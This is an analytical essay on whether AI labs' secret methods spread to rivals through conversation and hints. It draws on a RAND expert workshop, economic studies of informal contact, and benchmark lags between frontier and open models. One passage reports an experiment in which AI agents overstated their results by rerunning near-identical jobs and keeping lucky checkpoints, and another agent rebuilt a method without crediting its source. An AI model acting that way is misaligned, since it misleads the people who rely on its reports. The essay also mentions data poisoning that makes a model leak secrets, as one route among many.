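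People who have passed on secrets also tend to play down the value of what they shared, as George Hotz did with GPT-4's design. They have some reason to say that a leak does no harm, and people who sell security have some reason to say that it does.

### RAND's workshop

In a more systematic RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited twenty experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten filled in worksheets remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They promised not to attribute remarks to individuals, which should have made people from the laboratories' security teams more willing to speak.

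The experts considered 44 routes by which somebody could obtain an algorithmic insight without permission. RAND had drawn up 38 of them for a 2024 report on protecting model weights. The other six were new:

- elicitation
- former employees who carry knowledge away
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- shoulder surfing, meaning reading somebody's screen in passing
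- poisoned training data that causes a model to leak secrets later

Most of these would be of little help in stealing a model's weights, which are an enormous file, but they become serious when the target is an idea. One theme the researchers identified in the experts' remarks was that an insight is an idea a person can share in a 30-minute call. The same theme included the importance of knowing what does not work.

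For each route, the experts judged how feasible it was for five levels of attacker, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with a thousand people and up to a billion dollars. They rated human intelligence (getting secrets from people rather than from machines) as highly feasible at every level and consistently called it the highest-priority threat. RAND's researchers concluded that employees who reveal sensitive information in casual conversation, conference presentations or social settings are a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address.

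The ranking applies to RAND's whole human intelligence category, which includes bribery, extortion, seduction and planting a spy as a job candidate, as well as elicitation and former employees. An expert could rank the category first because of bribery and still consider talk at parties a minor risk. The researchers' examples of routes open even to amateurs include former employees, stolen passwords and social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attacker), but not elicitation. They cite an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalization, so readers can't look up how elicitation compared with the rest.

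The scores also show only how widely the experts considered a route feasible. RAND did not measure how often each route succeeds or how much damage it does. The experts marked each route as feasible or not, and the researchers combined the marks into a score from 1 to 5. If nineteen of the twenty experts thought elicitation was feasible, it would score close to 5 whether they expected it to succeed once in ten years or every week.

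Most of the participants were also better placed to judge whether a stranger could get a researcher to talk than how much time the answer would save a competitor. The second question is one for people who train models, and RAND lists only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety. Eight worked in security engineering or security leadership, and three specialised in human intelligence.

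The participants' backgrounds clearly influenced some of their answers. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and similar measures were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential. But the two groups overwhelmingly agreed about the danger from people. Only three of the twenty participants specialized in human intelligence, so the ranking probably doesn't just reflect specialists promoting their own field.

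RAND's experts and Aschenbrenner should not be treated as independent sources, because his essay had circulated widely for eleven months when the workshop met in the same city, and participants from AI security had probably read it. The experts' statement that the idea behind the transformer could leak at a party was hypothetical, since Google had published the transformer. The testimony shows that informed people believe conversation leaks secrets and can explain how it would happen, but it includes no named insight that reached a competitor this way.

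### How elicitation works

Elicitation depends on the other person not noticing it. Suppose a visitor at a conference dinner wants to know whether a laboratory still uses process reward models. Asking one of its researchers directly would put them on guard, so the visitor complains that their own process reward model is too easy to fool, and adds that the big laboratories must have solved this long ago. The researcher, who knows that their team gave up on the method in the spring, replies that it isn't so simple. To the researcher this feels like sympathizing with a colleague, but the visitor has learned that the method probably failed.

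In the earlier search model with four candidate methods, each such answer shortens the follower's average search by a month and a half. If the visitor has similar conversations with two more researchers, and each rules out another method, only the right one is left. Each researcher reveals just one failure, which may seem too minor to protect, but the visitor can combine their answers to work out which method the laboratory uses.

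Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give several reasons why AI researchers are easy targets. Their culture values open discussion, so a technical question from a stranger seems normal. They may not know which details their employer considers secret and which it would publish, and this has changed since 2023. Poster sessions exist so that strangers can ask about methods, and people are even less guarded at the dinners and receptions that follow. The same approach works in technical forums and chat groups, where the questioner doesn't need to travel.

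Elicitation has limits that the experts' feasibility ratings don't capture. The questioner must know enough machine learning to ask a natural question and recognise the important part of the answer. A rival's researcher can do this easily, but an intelligence officer would need a lot of preparation. The person questioned may also be wrong, out of date or deliberately misleading. At a large laboratory, someone who works on one part of a model may know little more than rumours about the rest.

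Information also becomes less accurate as people repeat it. Suppose a claim about which of four methods works starts out correct, and each retelling has an 80% chance of preserving it. After three retellings, the chance that it is still intact is about 51%, roughly twice the 25% chance of guessing the right method. After seven, it is about 21%, so a follower would do no better by listening than by guessing. The Navier–Stokes rumour was already badly wrong by the time OpenAI heard it. Gossip within a city therefore probably helps followers most when they are one or two conversations from the source, which favours companies with staff in San Francisco over those that hear the gossip in Hangzhou.

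Job interviews are an even better setting than parties for extracting information, because the candidate wants to impress and the interviewer is expected to ask about past work. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Apple alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires. A candidate who hears a codename may assume that the interviewer already knows about the project and that there is little left to protect. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, so the company could easily have learned the names. The allegation is unproven, but a lawsuit can force both sides to produce interview notes and messages, which would be better evidence of what people gave away than anything the essayists and workshop participants have offered.

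## What studies of other industries show about informal talk

Interviews can't establish how many ideas pass through conversation, but economists have tried to measure this in other fields, where patents and academic citations provide a record. The main difficulty is that people choose whom they talk to. If engineers from two companies often have lunch together and the companies make similar products, an idea may have spread over lunch, or the engineers may be meeting because they already work on the same problem. A convincing study needs something unrelated to people's work that changes who meets whom.

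### Casual contact and new ideas

The closing of America's saloons was one such change. Before national Prohibition, counties could decide whether to allow saloons unless their state overruled them. When a state banned alcohol, counties that had allowed saloons lost them, while little changed in counties that were already dry. In *Bar Talk*, Andrews (2021) compared patenting in the two groups. The main comparison covers only counties that had kept the same law for at least five years and voted in line with it in the state referendum, so a change in local attitudes is unlikely to explain the results.

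After a ban on alcohol, the number of patents a year in formerly wet counties fell by 8% to 18% relative to counties in the same state that were already dry, depending on the sample and method. The drop was largest in the first three years. Patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years, probably because people had found other places to meet, including illegal bars.

Andrews gives good reasons to blame the loss of conversation rather than the loss of alcohol. Women rarely went to saloons, and their patenting didn't fall. Patents fell by 9% among inventors with typically Irish or German surnames, whose communities had many saloons, but by only 1.4%, which may be noise, among inventors with Scandinavian, Jewish, Greek or Italian surnames, who drank in public less often. It also made little difference whether a state banned alcohol completely or still let people drink at home.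 Other businesses in the formerly wet counties closed no faster than those in dry ones, so Andrews found no sign of a wider slump.

Patents with a single inventor fell about as much as patents overall, so people had apparently picked up ideas in saloons that they then developed alone, as well as finding partners there. Even after the total recovered, inventors in the formerly wet counties were working with new people and on different kinds of inventions. Conversation therefore seems to influence what people choose to work on, and a hint would help a follower in the same way.

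The study's main weakness is that Andrews had no record of what people said in saloons and had to infer the role of conversation from who patented less. It measures how much people invented, so it also can't show that secrets passed between companies.

Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, measured more directly who met whom. They used smartphone location data from 2016 and 2017 to identify about 51,500 people who worked for patenting companies in and around Silicon Valley. They counted a meeting when phones from two workplaces each spent at least ten minutes of the same half-hour in the same square, about 150 metres on each side. They checked whether companies whose staff met more often also cited each other's patents more often.

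Companies with related research arrange meetings on purpose, so Atkin and colleagues looked for encounters that had nothing to do with research. Suppose a caterer is next to Apple and a medical equipment company is next to Google. The two neighbours have no business with each other, but their staff often end up in the same restaurants because of where they live and how they travel. Apple's and Google's staff probably cross paths for the same reasons, so the economists used the neighbours' encounters to predict how often Apple's and Google's staff met. They left out encounters within five kilometres of either company, in case the company had chosen its location to be near certain people.

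By one estimate, a quarter fewer meetings would reduce citations between companies by about 8%. A rougher calculation is that if a quarter of office staff worked from home, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by 5%. Meetings mainly affected whether one company cited another at all, and had less effect on how many times.

Chance encounters appear to matter as well as planned ones. The estimates were similar whether the economists used the neighbours' encounters during working hours or those on evenings and weekends, which should have less influence on where people arrange business meetings. The economists suspect that useful encounters are mostly between acquaintances, such as former colleagues who meet in a queue for coffee. If so, a follower would gain more from sending staff who used to work in Silicon Valley back for a week than from sending newcomers.

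*Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, a later economics paper, calls this perhaps the most direct and compelling evidence that knowledge passes between firms. But the data can't show whether two people who spent ten minutes on the same city block spoke to each other. The economists also couldn't tell whether meetings led companies to learn more in total or only to cite people they had met instead of others.

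A patent citation also refers to a document that anyone can read, so an encounter can at most have drawn an engineer's attention to a published invention. The study is therefore good evidence for hints that pick out one published idea among hundreds, but it doesn't measure how often people give away secrets.

A cancelled meeting provided a similar test for academic conferences. In August 2012 the American Political Science Association called off its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already complete, so de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, could identify the papers that would have been presented. They compared these with papers from the previous three years' meetings. To account for differences between years, they made the same comparison for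 a similar conference in the Midwest that went ahead as usual.

Within four years, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited at least once. De Leon and McQuillin estimate that the share would have been five to six percentage points higher if the meeting had taken place. By this estimate, a conference presentation raises a paper's chance of being cited by about 40%. Participants still received the printed programme, so they could see who was working on what. They missed only the presentations and the conversations around them.

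For less established authors, the gain seems to have come mainly from improving the paper after comments or finding the motivation to finish it. Better-known authors gained citations specifically from people in the same session, which suggests that listeners learned something they later used. A laboratory's researcher who gives a talk may likewise learn from the questions, so a talk that helps rivals can also help the laboratory.

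The study covers one large political science meeting, and its estimate is uncertain. When the economists compared only closely matched papers, the four-year effect was about the same size but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Political scientists also want everyone to hear about their work, whereas staff at an AI laboratory are supposed to keep some of theirs secret.

### What rivals tell each other

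In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) studied what competing companies reveal to each other when they have a reason to keep quiet. He interviewed managers, mostly by telephone, at eleven companies that ran American minimills, which are steel plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces. The companies were the four largest producers, six others chosen at random, and Quanex, which he added because others in the industry described it as an exception. All except Quanex said they regularly traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

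A trade usually began when an engineer with a problem phoned someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer helped if the answer was useful but not vital to his own company, and if the caller seemed knowledgeable enough to return the favour later. Nobody kept count of the favours, but managers insisted that the exchange had to be mutual.

Von Hippel uses a simple model to explain when two rival companies gain from trading techniques. Suppose each has a technique that the other lacks. Let R be what a company earns from a technique its rival also has, and let ΔR be the extra it earns if its rival lacks it. If both companies keep their techniques secret, each earns R + ΔR. If they trade, each loses ΔR on its own technique but gains R from the other's, for a total of 2R. Trading is therefore more profitable when R is greater than ΔR.

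For example, if R is $3 million, a company can expect the following earnings:

| What happens | If ΔR is $1 million | If ΔR is $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies share | $6 million | $6 million |
| Both keep quiet | $4 million | $8 million |
| It learns the rival's technique but keeps its own secret | $7 million | $11 million |
| It shares but gets nothing back | $3 million | $3 million |

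Both companies do better by sharing when being the only one with a technique is worth $1 million, and by keeping quiet when it is worth $5 million. In the first case, either company could earn still more by taking help and giving none, but the other would probably stop helping it.

Most know-how in von Hippel's interviews was of the less valuable kind, because a competent engineer could have worked it out with enough time and money. In one example, a machine kept jamming at a factory that made waferboard, a wood product similar to plywood. Competitors had learned to prevent this by controlling the moisture in the wood, and they explained how. Without their help, the factory could have kept clearing the machine by hand.

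The value of keeping know-how secret can also change quickly. Aerospace engineers said they exchanged most know-how freely, but stopped when a competition for an important government contract approached. A rival would not have had time to develop a technique it lacked before the deadline, so even ordinary know-how was briefly worth protecting. They started sharing again after the government awarded the contract.

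Engineers sometimes misjudged what was worth protecting. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because it was the only one that could roll a particular steel shape. The premium was large, given that ordinary wire rod cost $284 a ton to make in 1981. The company apparently lost its advantage when production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, and its sales department was furious. The testimony about San Francisco includes no case this specific.

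Von Hippel couldn't check what the managers told him about their trading, and he had only anecdotes to test the model with. But their accounts were detailed and similar, and few managers would have had an obvious reason to invent stories about helping competitors. The bigger uncertainty is how common such trading is elsewhere. In pilot interviews, von Hippel found it widespread in aerospace but rare or absent among makers of powdered-metal parts. Quanex, which considered itself a specialty steel maker, said secrecy was normal among its competitors.

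Informal exchange may have helped whole regions as well as individual companies. In *Regional Advantage*, AnnaLee Saxenian compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. She drew on more than a hundred interviews and concluded that Silicon Valley did better partly because its companies cooperated more. Route 128 companies were more secretive, and their engineers had less contact with people at other firms. Saxenian's *The Growth of Silicon Valley* puts informal cooperation on a par with better-known causes of the region's early success, such as Stanford University and military spending.

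A comparison of two regions can't isolate the effect of talk, because Silicon Valley's engineers also changed employers more often and took their skills and knowledge with them. The best-known account of the talk is by the writer Tom Wolfe, who in 1983 described semiconductor engineers gossiping and swapping stories in bars after work. Andrews quotes it, as do Atkin and colleagues, but it is an anecdote about what engineers discussed and doesn't show what their employers did with the information. Saxenian's evidence is also about the success of a region, and a company can lose its lead over its neighbours even when the region is doing well.

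### Why skill is harder to pass on

The sociologist Harry Collins studied the TEA laser, a powerful type of gas laser that originated in Quebec. Its inventors had published the design, but Collins recalled in a *Physics Today* Q&A that everyone who tried to build one from written articles failed. They ended up with something that looked like a laser but produced no beam.

One reason was the length of the wire between the laser's upper electrode and its capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The laser needs a sudden burst of current from the capacitor, and a long wire has too much inductance, which slows the burst. A circuit diagram shows that two parts are connected but not how far apart they should be. Builders who had only the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Those who had visited a working laboratory copied the metal frame they had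 seen there, which held the capacitor near the electrode. They could do this without knowing why the frame mattered.

Collins (1974) used this case of tacit knowledge in *The TEA Set* to argue that the social circles sociologists had identified among scientists were unlikely to match the groups that shared a way of working. By the same reasoning, evidence that researchers from two AI laboratories go to the same parties doesn't show that both laboratories can build the same model.

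Knowing that a result is possible may help little when the skill to reproduce it is missing. Physicists in Russia measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly vibrations in the crystal die away. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that nobody in the West repeated the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. He attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached Western laboratories. Doubts about the Russian results may explain some of the rest, since a laboratory that doesn't believe a claim has less reason to keep trying to reproduce it.

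These studies cover only a few laboratories, and the laboratories decided who visited whom. Von Hippel notes that nearly all the laser laboratories Collins studied preferred to give information to people who could offer something in return. Those invited may therefore have been more capable to begin with, which could explain some of their success. It wouldn't explain why the length of one wire caused so much trouble.

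Collins's findings seem to conflict with the economists' finding that even a casual encounter can spread an idea, because the studies measured different things. A researcher can cite a patent or a paper without being able to reproduce what it describes. The inventors in Andrews's study had to produce something new, but many were machinists and carpenters who already had the skills to act on an idea they heard in a saloon. Collins's laser builders had to learn something that nobody around them knew how to do.

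Von Hippel's interviews fit this explanation. An engineer whose machine worked except for one specific fault could get enough help from a telephone call. When a company was setting up unfamiliar equipment, a competitor sometimes sent people to help.

A follower should therefore be able to learn from a podcast remark which approach to pursue, but little of the skill needed to pursue it. Such remarks will be most useful to followers that already have most of that skill. DeepSeek could have acted on what OpenAI's researchers said about o1 because it was already working on similar methods, whereas a start-up that had never trained a large model would not have known how to begin.

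Sometimes, though, the missing skill is a fact that nobody has thought to mention. The four-word instruction "keep the wire short" would have saved the laser builders a lot of trouble. Once an expert has diagnosed a fault, a listener with the same fault can use the answer immediately. The Moonshot engineer's remark about switching some parameters to a more precise number format is an example. Such remarks are useful only if the speaker knows which detail matters and the listener happens to have the same problem.

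Podcasts also differ from the conversations in these studies because the audience can't reply. Andrews quotes the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who visited the United States during Prohibition and thought the cinema a poor substitute for the tavern because a filmgoer only has to watch, while "in a tavern he has to talk." None of these studies measured the effect of recorded interviews or public posts, which reach the most people, so their estimates apply better to private conversation.

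### What carries over to AI laboratories

The study by Atkin and colleagues is the closest match, since it covers technology companies in the region where the leading American laboratories now work. Staff at a laboratory in Hangzhou rarely meet those laboratories' staff by chance, so they have to rely on public remarks, conferences and people who move between the two countries. The 8% estimate applies to companies that are already near one another, and it may not hold even for nearby companies elsewhere, because the region studied is famous for informal contact.

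No one can convert that estimate into months of lead either. Companies patent inventions they are willing to publish, while the methods that matter most to an AI laboratory's lead are the ones it keeps secret. Secrets may spread less easily than patented ideas because engineers are careful with them, but each secret that gets out could matter more because the listener couldn't have read it anywhere.

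Von Hippel's model predicts that a training method will stay secret if it accounts for most of a laboratory's lead, because exclusive use of it is worth far more than anything a rival is likely to offer in exchange. The model also predicts that staff will freely discuss small fixes that a rival could find in a week, and that they will say less just before a major launch. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on AI laboratories.

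The model assumes that engineers act in their employer's interest, which is not always true. An engineer who hopes to work for a rival has a personal reason to help it. Von Hippel thought this would cause limited harm, because companies don't want to hire someone who betrays vital secrets. That may be too optimistic for AI, where companies compete hard for researchers and may care more about a candidate's knowledge than their discretion.

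Most podcast listeners give nothing back, so speaking on a podcast isn't a trade. Von Hippel discussed a similar case from nineteenth-century England, where some ironmakers publicly revealed how they had made their furnaces taller and their air blasts hotter. The economic historian Robert Allen, who discovered this, couldn't fully explain why they would help their competitors. Von Hippel suspected that they had published only what was no longer secret and traded the rest privately. If AI researchers behave in the same way, what they share in public will tend to be older and less valuable than what they share with friends. The interviews about o1 only partly fit this pattern, because Noam Brown's comments about backtracking went beyond OpenAI's announcement.

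Software is also easier to reproduce than a laser. Someone who copies code gets every detail, including those nobody has recognized as important, much as a visitor could copy the metal frame. Even a written report can be enough in machine learning, where many researchers use the same public tools and can run a small test in hours. Outside groups got DeepSeek's R1 recipe to work on small models within weeks. Collins's laser builders couldn't get comparable results from the articles they had.

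This advantage applies mainly to publications and stolen files, and much less to conversation. Some of the skill needed for the largest training runs also remains tacit. A number format that works in a small test may cause problems in a run on thousands of chips, and few engineers have enough experience of such runs to recognise the signs.

The cost of computing power is perhaps the biggest difference between frontier AI and the saloons. A machinist who heard a good idea could try it with his own tools, and Andrews found that patenting fell almost as soon as the saloons closed. Most people who hear a remark about training a frontier model can't afford to test it at full scale. Those who can are mostly at large laboratories, which, in the search model described earlier, gain the least time from a hint. A trick that speeds up the training of small models could spread much as ideas did in the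 saloons, because a student with a single graphics card can try it the same evening.

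## How fast followers catch up with and without a published method

The leading laboratories stopped publishing most of their methods in 2023. If methods were hard to learn without a paper, followers should have fallen further behind after that. Release dates and benchmark scores give a rough estimate of how long each follower took to catch up, but they don't show which sources it learned from.

### How far behind the followers are

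The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. That date was on average four months earlier.

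That figure depends on a lenient test. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the average gap grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by the stricter test Kimi was at least five months behind.

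The scores suggest a similar gap. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Even seven months may understate the gap. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two kinds of benchmark and found the gap almost twice as large on the private ones. Some of that difference may come from bugs at the outside hosting companies that people who run private benchmarks often use to keep their questions secret, since those bugs can lower an open model's score. Epoch's index also leaves out models that closed laboratories have not released, such as the one that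 solved Navier–Stokes.

Other comparisons give figures in the same range. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, from October 2026, and one of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

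### Whether secrecy has lengthened the lead

Closed models' lead over open-weight models has changed little on Epoch AI's measure. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since January 2023. Its 2026 figures are one month and one point higher, a small difference given that the choice of statistical test alone changes the estimate by two months. The data also has almost no baseline from before the years of secrecy, because it starts only ten weeks before OpenAI released its uninformative GPT-4 report.

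Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, the firm that had described GPT-4's architecture, found that open models were taking less time to catch up with closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. For reasoning models, this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

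Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But they chose the benchmarks partly by taste, and the result depends on which model they count as the leader. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models needed six months to pass it, which is less than a third shorter than 8.5 months.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports a contrary result on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, where no open model had matched o1's advance after 11 months. Depending on the test, then, followers took four months, 8.5 months or more than 11 months to match the same generation of model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a model can catch up in coding and still trail elsewhere. The measured lag also depends on the direction of measurement. Epoch looks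 back from a follower's current score to see how old that level is, while Cloutier and colleagues look forward from a leader's release to see when a follower reaches it. On any given date, the two answers will differ if the gap is growing or shrinking.

Release dates also leave out the time a finished model spends inside the company. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so OpenAI's staff knew how the model had turned out about seven months before the public could use it. A hint is probably most useful to followers in that period, because they can't yet learn the same thing by using the model.

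Followers can also reproduce a method months before they release a model that uses it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether laboratories with little computing power can compete, repeats hearsay that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic didn't release one until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, more than five months after the announcement. If the hearsay is right, the release dates make Anthropic's delay look more than ten times as long as it was. Anthropic would also have caught up before OpenAI's researchers gave interviews in early October, so those interviews couldn't have helped.

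### How GPT-3 spread

The best evidence from the years of open publication is Ben Cottier's 2022 study, with Rethink Priorities, of how models like GPT-3 spread. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a detailed paper but did not release the weights. Cottier found that most followers did incremental research, using the published method as the starting point for a similar model rather than trying to copy GPT-3 exactly. Lack of access to computing power held them back most, followed by a shortage of people with the engineering skill to run such large training jobs.

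In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing how it had built GPT-3. Outside researchers couldn't get the weights of a model that size until Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication, in May 2022, 23 months later by the dates in Epoch AI's data. Other companies had trained models on GPT-3's scale sooner but kept the weights private, so this gap overstates how long the method took to learn. It does show that a good paper is of limited use to people who can't afford the chips to train the model.

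Both obstacles are lower now. Several followers have large clusters and staff who have used them, and any follower can study the leader's product or train on its output. American leaders now publish less about their methods, but DeepSeek and Moonshot release reports and weights, so followers can learn a great deal from each other. Open-weight lags are therefore far shorter than 23 months even though the leaders have become more secretive. That secrecy may still have made the lags longer than they would otherwise have been.

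### Published and unpublished techniques compared

A more direct approach is to compare techniques that developers published in full with techniques they only hinted at. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a useful case because rivals first learned about it when DeepMind showed its results at a conference in late 2020. DeepMind didn't publish the full method until July 2021.

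Epoch AI's essay describes how a small academic team built its own system, RoseTTAFold, before DeepMind published the method behind AlphaFold 2. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 went directly from aligned sequences of related proteins to a finished structure, and that it used attention and a component that handles shapes consistently regardless of rotation. It didn't know the exact architecture, the loss functions (the formulas that score errors during training) or the training tricks. RoseTTAFold came out after seven months, on the same day as DeepMind's paper. It averaged about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute.

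DeepSeek's R1 shows what can happen when a developer publishes both a method and the weights. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert as observing that many Chinese companies needed only six months to come close to the best open models. Some had started work on foundation models only after DeepSeek's success.

| Technique | What followers could learn from its developer | First credible follower | Months | How close it came |
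|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Detailed paper | OPT-175B (open weights) | 23 | About the same size |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Report and weights | Several Chinese companies | About 6 | Roughly comparable models |
| AlphaFold 2 | Outline of the method | RoseTTAFold | 7 | 80% accuracy against 90% |
| o1 | Announcement and interviews | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Level in contest mathematics |
| Olympiad proofs in ordinary language | Posts on X | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 4 | Also gold-medal level |

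Followers took an average of 14.5 months to catch up on the two published techniques and 5 months on the other three. GPT-3 accounts for most of the difference, and its followers were short of chips rather than information, so the averages don't show that followers learn more from interviews than from papers.

The comparison would be weak even if it had come out the other way. There are only ten ways to pick two techniques from five, so the two published ones would come out fastest by luck one time in ten. The rows also measure different things. Outside groups got the R1 recipe working on small models within weeks, while the six months in the table is how long companies took to build strong general models. The table also has the same selection bias as the earlier cases, since it would leave out any technique that leaked but that nobody managed to reproduce.

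### An experiment with AI researchers

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by withholding a method from researchers who have never seen it. This is hard to do with people, who read the same papers, but a language model's knowledge is limited to its training data. Owen and Bye of Epoch AI relied on this in the experiment described earlier, in which AI agents tried to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method that trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

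Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each tried to beat a strong existing training method, using 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. Sol seems to have achieved that much by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

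Both agents also reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the ones that scored best by chance. Fable 5 described these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A follower that used such agents to test a hinted method could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether the method worked.

Among the newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Both it and Claude Fable 5.1, which had abandoned the method, still fell short of the paper's result.

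This is relevant to hints because the newer models started out knowing which direction worked. If that knowledge explains Astra's better score, then knowing the direction helps but isn't enough on its own. However, Astra is also a stronger model than Sol. It may write better code and read its experiments more carefully, so it might have beaten Sol's score without having seen the paper. Owen and Bye think memory explains most of Astra's result, partly because Astra searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". The search shows that Astra knew of the method, but not how much that knowledge improved its score.

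Owen and Bye's test of Fable 5 with the paper's text removed the difference in strength by comparing the model with itself. The model still fell short, so carrying out the idea must have been a serious obstacle in itself. A hint contains much less than a paper, so the experiment is better evidence of the limits of full publication than of the value of a hint. A closer test would give some runs of a model a single sentence about the method and other runs nothing. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with weaker agents and a much smaller training task, and found that a plain-language description helped only modestly.

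Other experiments have found that agents lack good ideas. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress towards the answers. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took five published papers, removed each one's method and asked an agent running on GPT-5 to beat the earlier methods. It succeeded in one of 15 runs. A hint should help most when an agent can do the engineering but can't find a good idea. Neither study gave agents a hint, so nobody knows how many of the 14 failed *ResearchGym* runs would have succeeded with a one-sentence hint.

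### What a month of lead is worth in compute

Converting lead time into computing power makes it easier to compare with other advantages. RAND cites research finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every eight months on average from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a follower that is L months behind on methods alone needs 2^(L/8) times the leader's compute to get the same result.

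That rate may be out of date, because one new method can change the pace considerably, as reasoning did. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, although extra compute explains part of the rise. The table therefore includes a hypothetical halving time of four months.

| Lag in methods | Compute needed if the halving time is 8 months | Compute needed if it is 4 months |
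|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months (the saving from a hint in the search model) | 1.3 times the leader's | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |

These multiples are small compared with the differences in what laboratories can spend. According to Epoch AI's essay, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At the eight-month rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods almost 27 months ahead of the leader's to match it. A hint that saves 3.3 months provides about an eighth of that lead.

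A single halving time is probably too simple, however. The 2026 study of developers' "secret sauce" found that methods matter much less at the frontier than below it. According to Epoch's essay, some innovations, including the transformer, save more compute as training runs get larger, so the same insight can be worth more to a richer laboratory.

The conversion also assumes that a laboratory that is behind in time is also behind in methods, which isn't always true. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. The formula implies that a follower four months behind should have needed 40% more compute than the leader. If Epoch's guess is anywhere near right, DeepSeek needed far less compute than OpenAI, so it must have had good methods of its own.

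### Why nobody can isolate the effect of hints

A follower can usually close a gap in several ways at once. Epoch AI's essay calls distillation the most convincing explanation for how laboratories with little compute keep up, and offers a guess that it reduces the compute they need several-fold. Distillation doesn't take much text. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. Of the four smaller models the essay lists, the largest scored 72.6% on AIME and the smallest 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion tokens.

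Some laboratories hire people who have done the work elsewhere and bring tacit knowledge that public interviews don't convey. Others may steal code, and they would have every reason to present the result as their own. Several may also reach the same idea independently because their models have become good enough for it to work. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024, before o1 appeared, every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute. They add that OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown had already pointed towards reasoning, so even a personnel announcement can be a hint.

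Epoch's essay treats gossip, staff moves and reconstruction from public information as a single route, and its author doubts that this route could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. One reason is that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so what they learn from others hasn't removed the need to experiment. Another is that a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model. With an average lag of four months, that leaves one month to work out the method. Many followers must therefore start before the leader's release, or add new training to a base model they already have.

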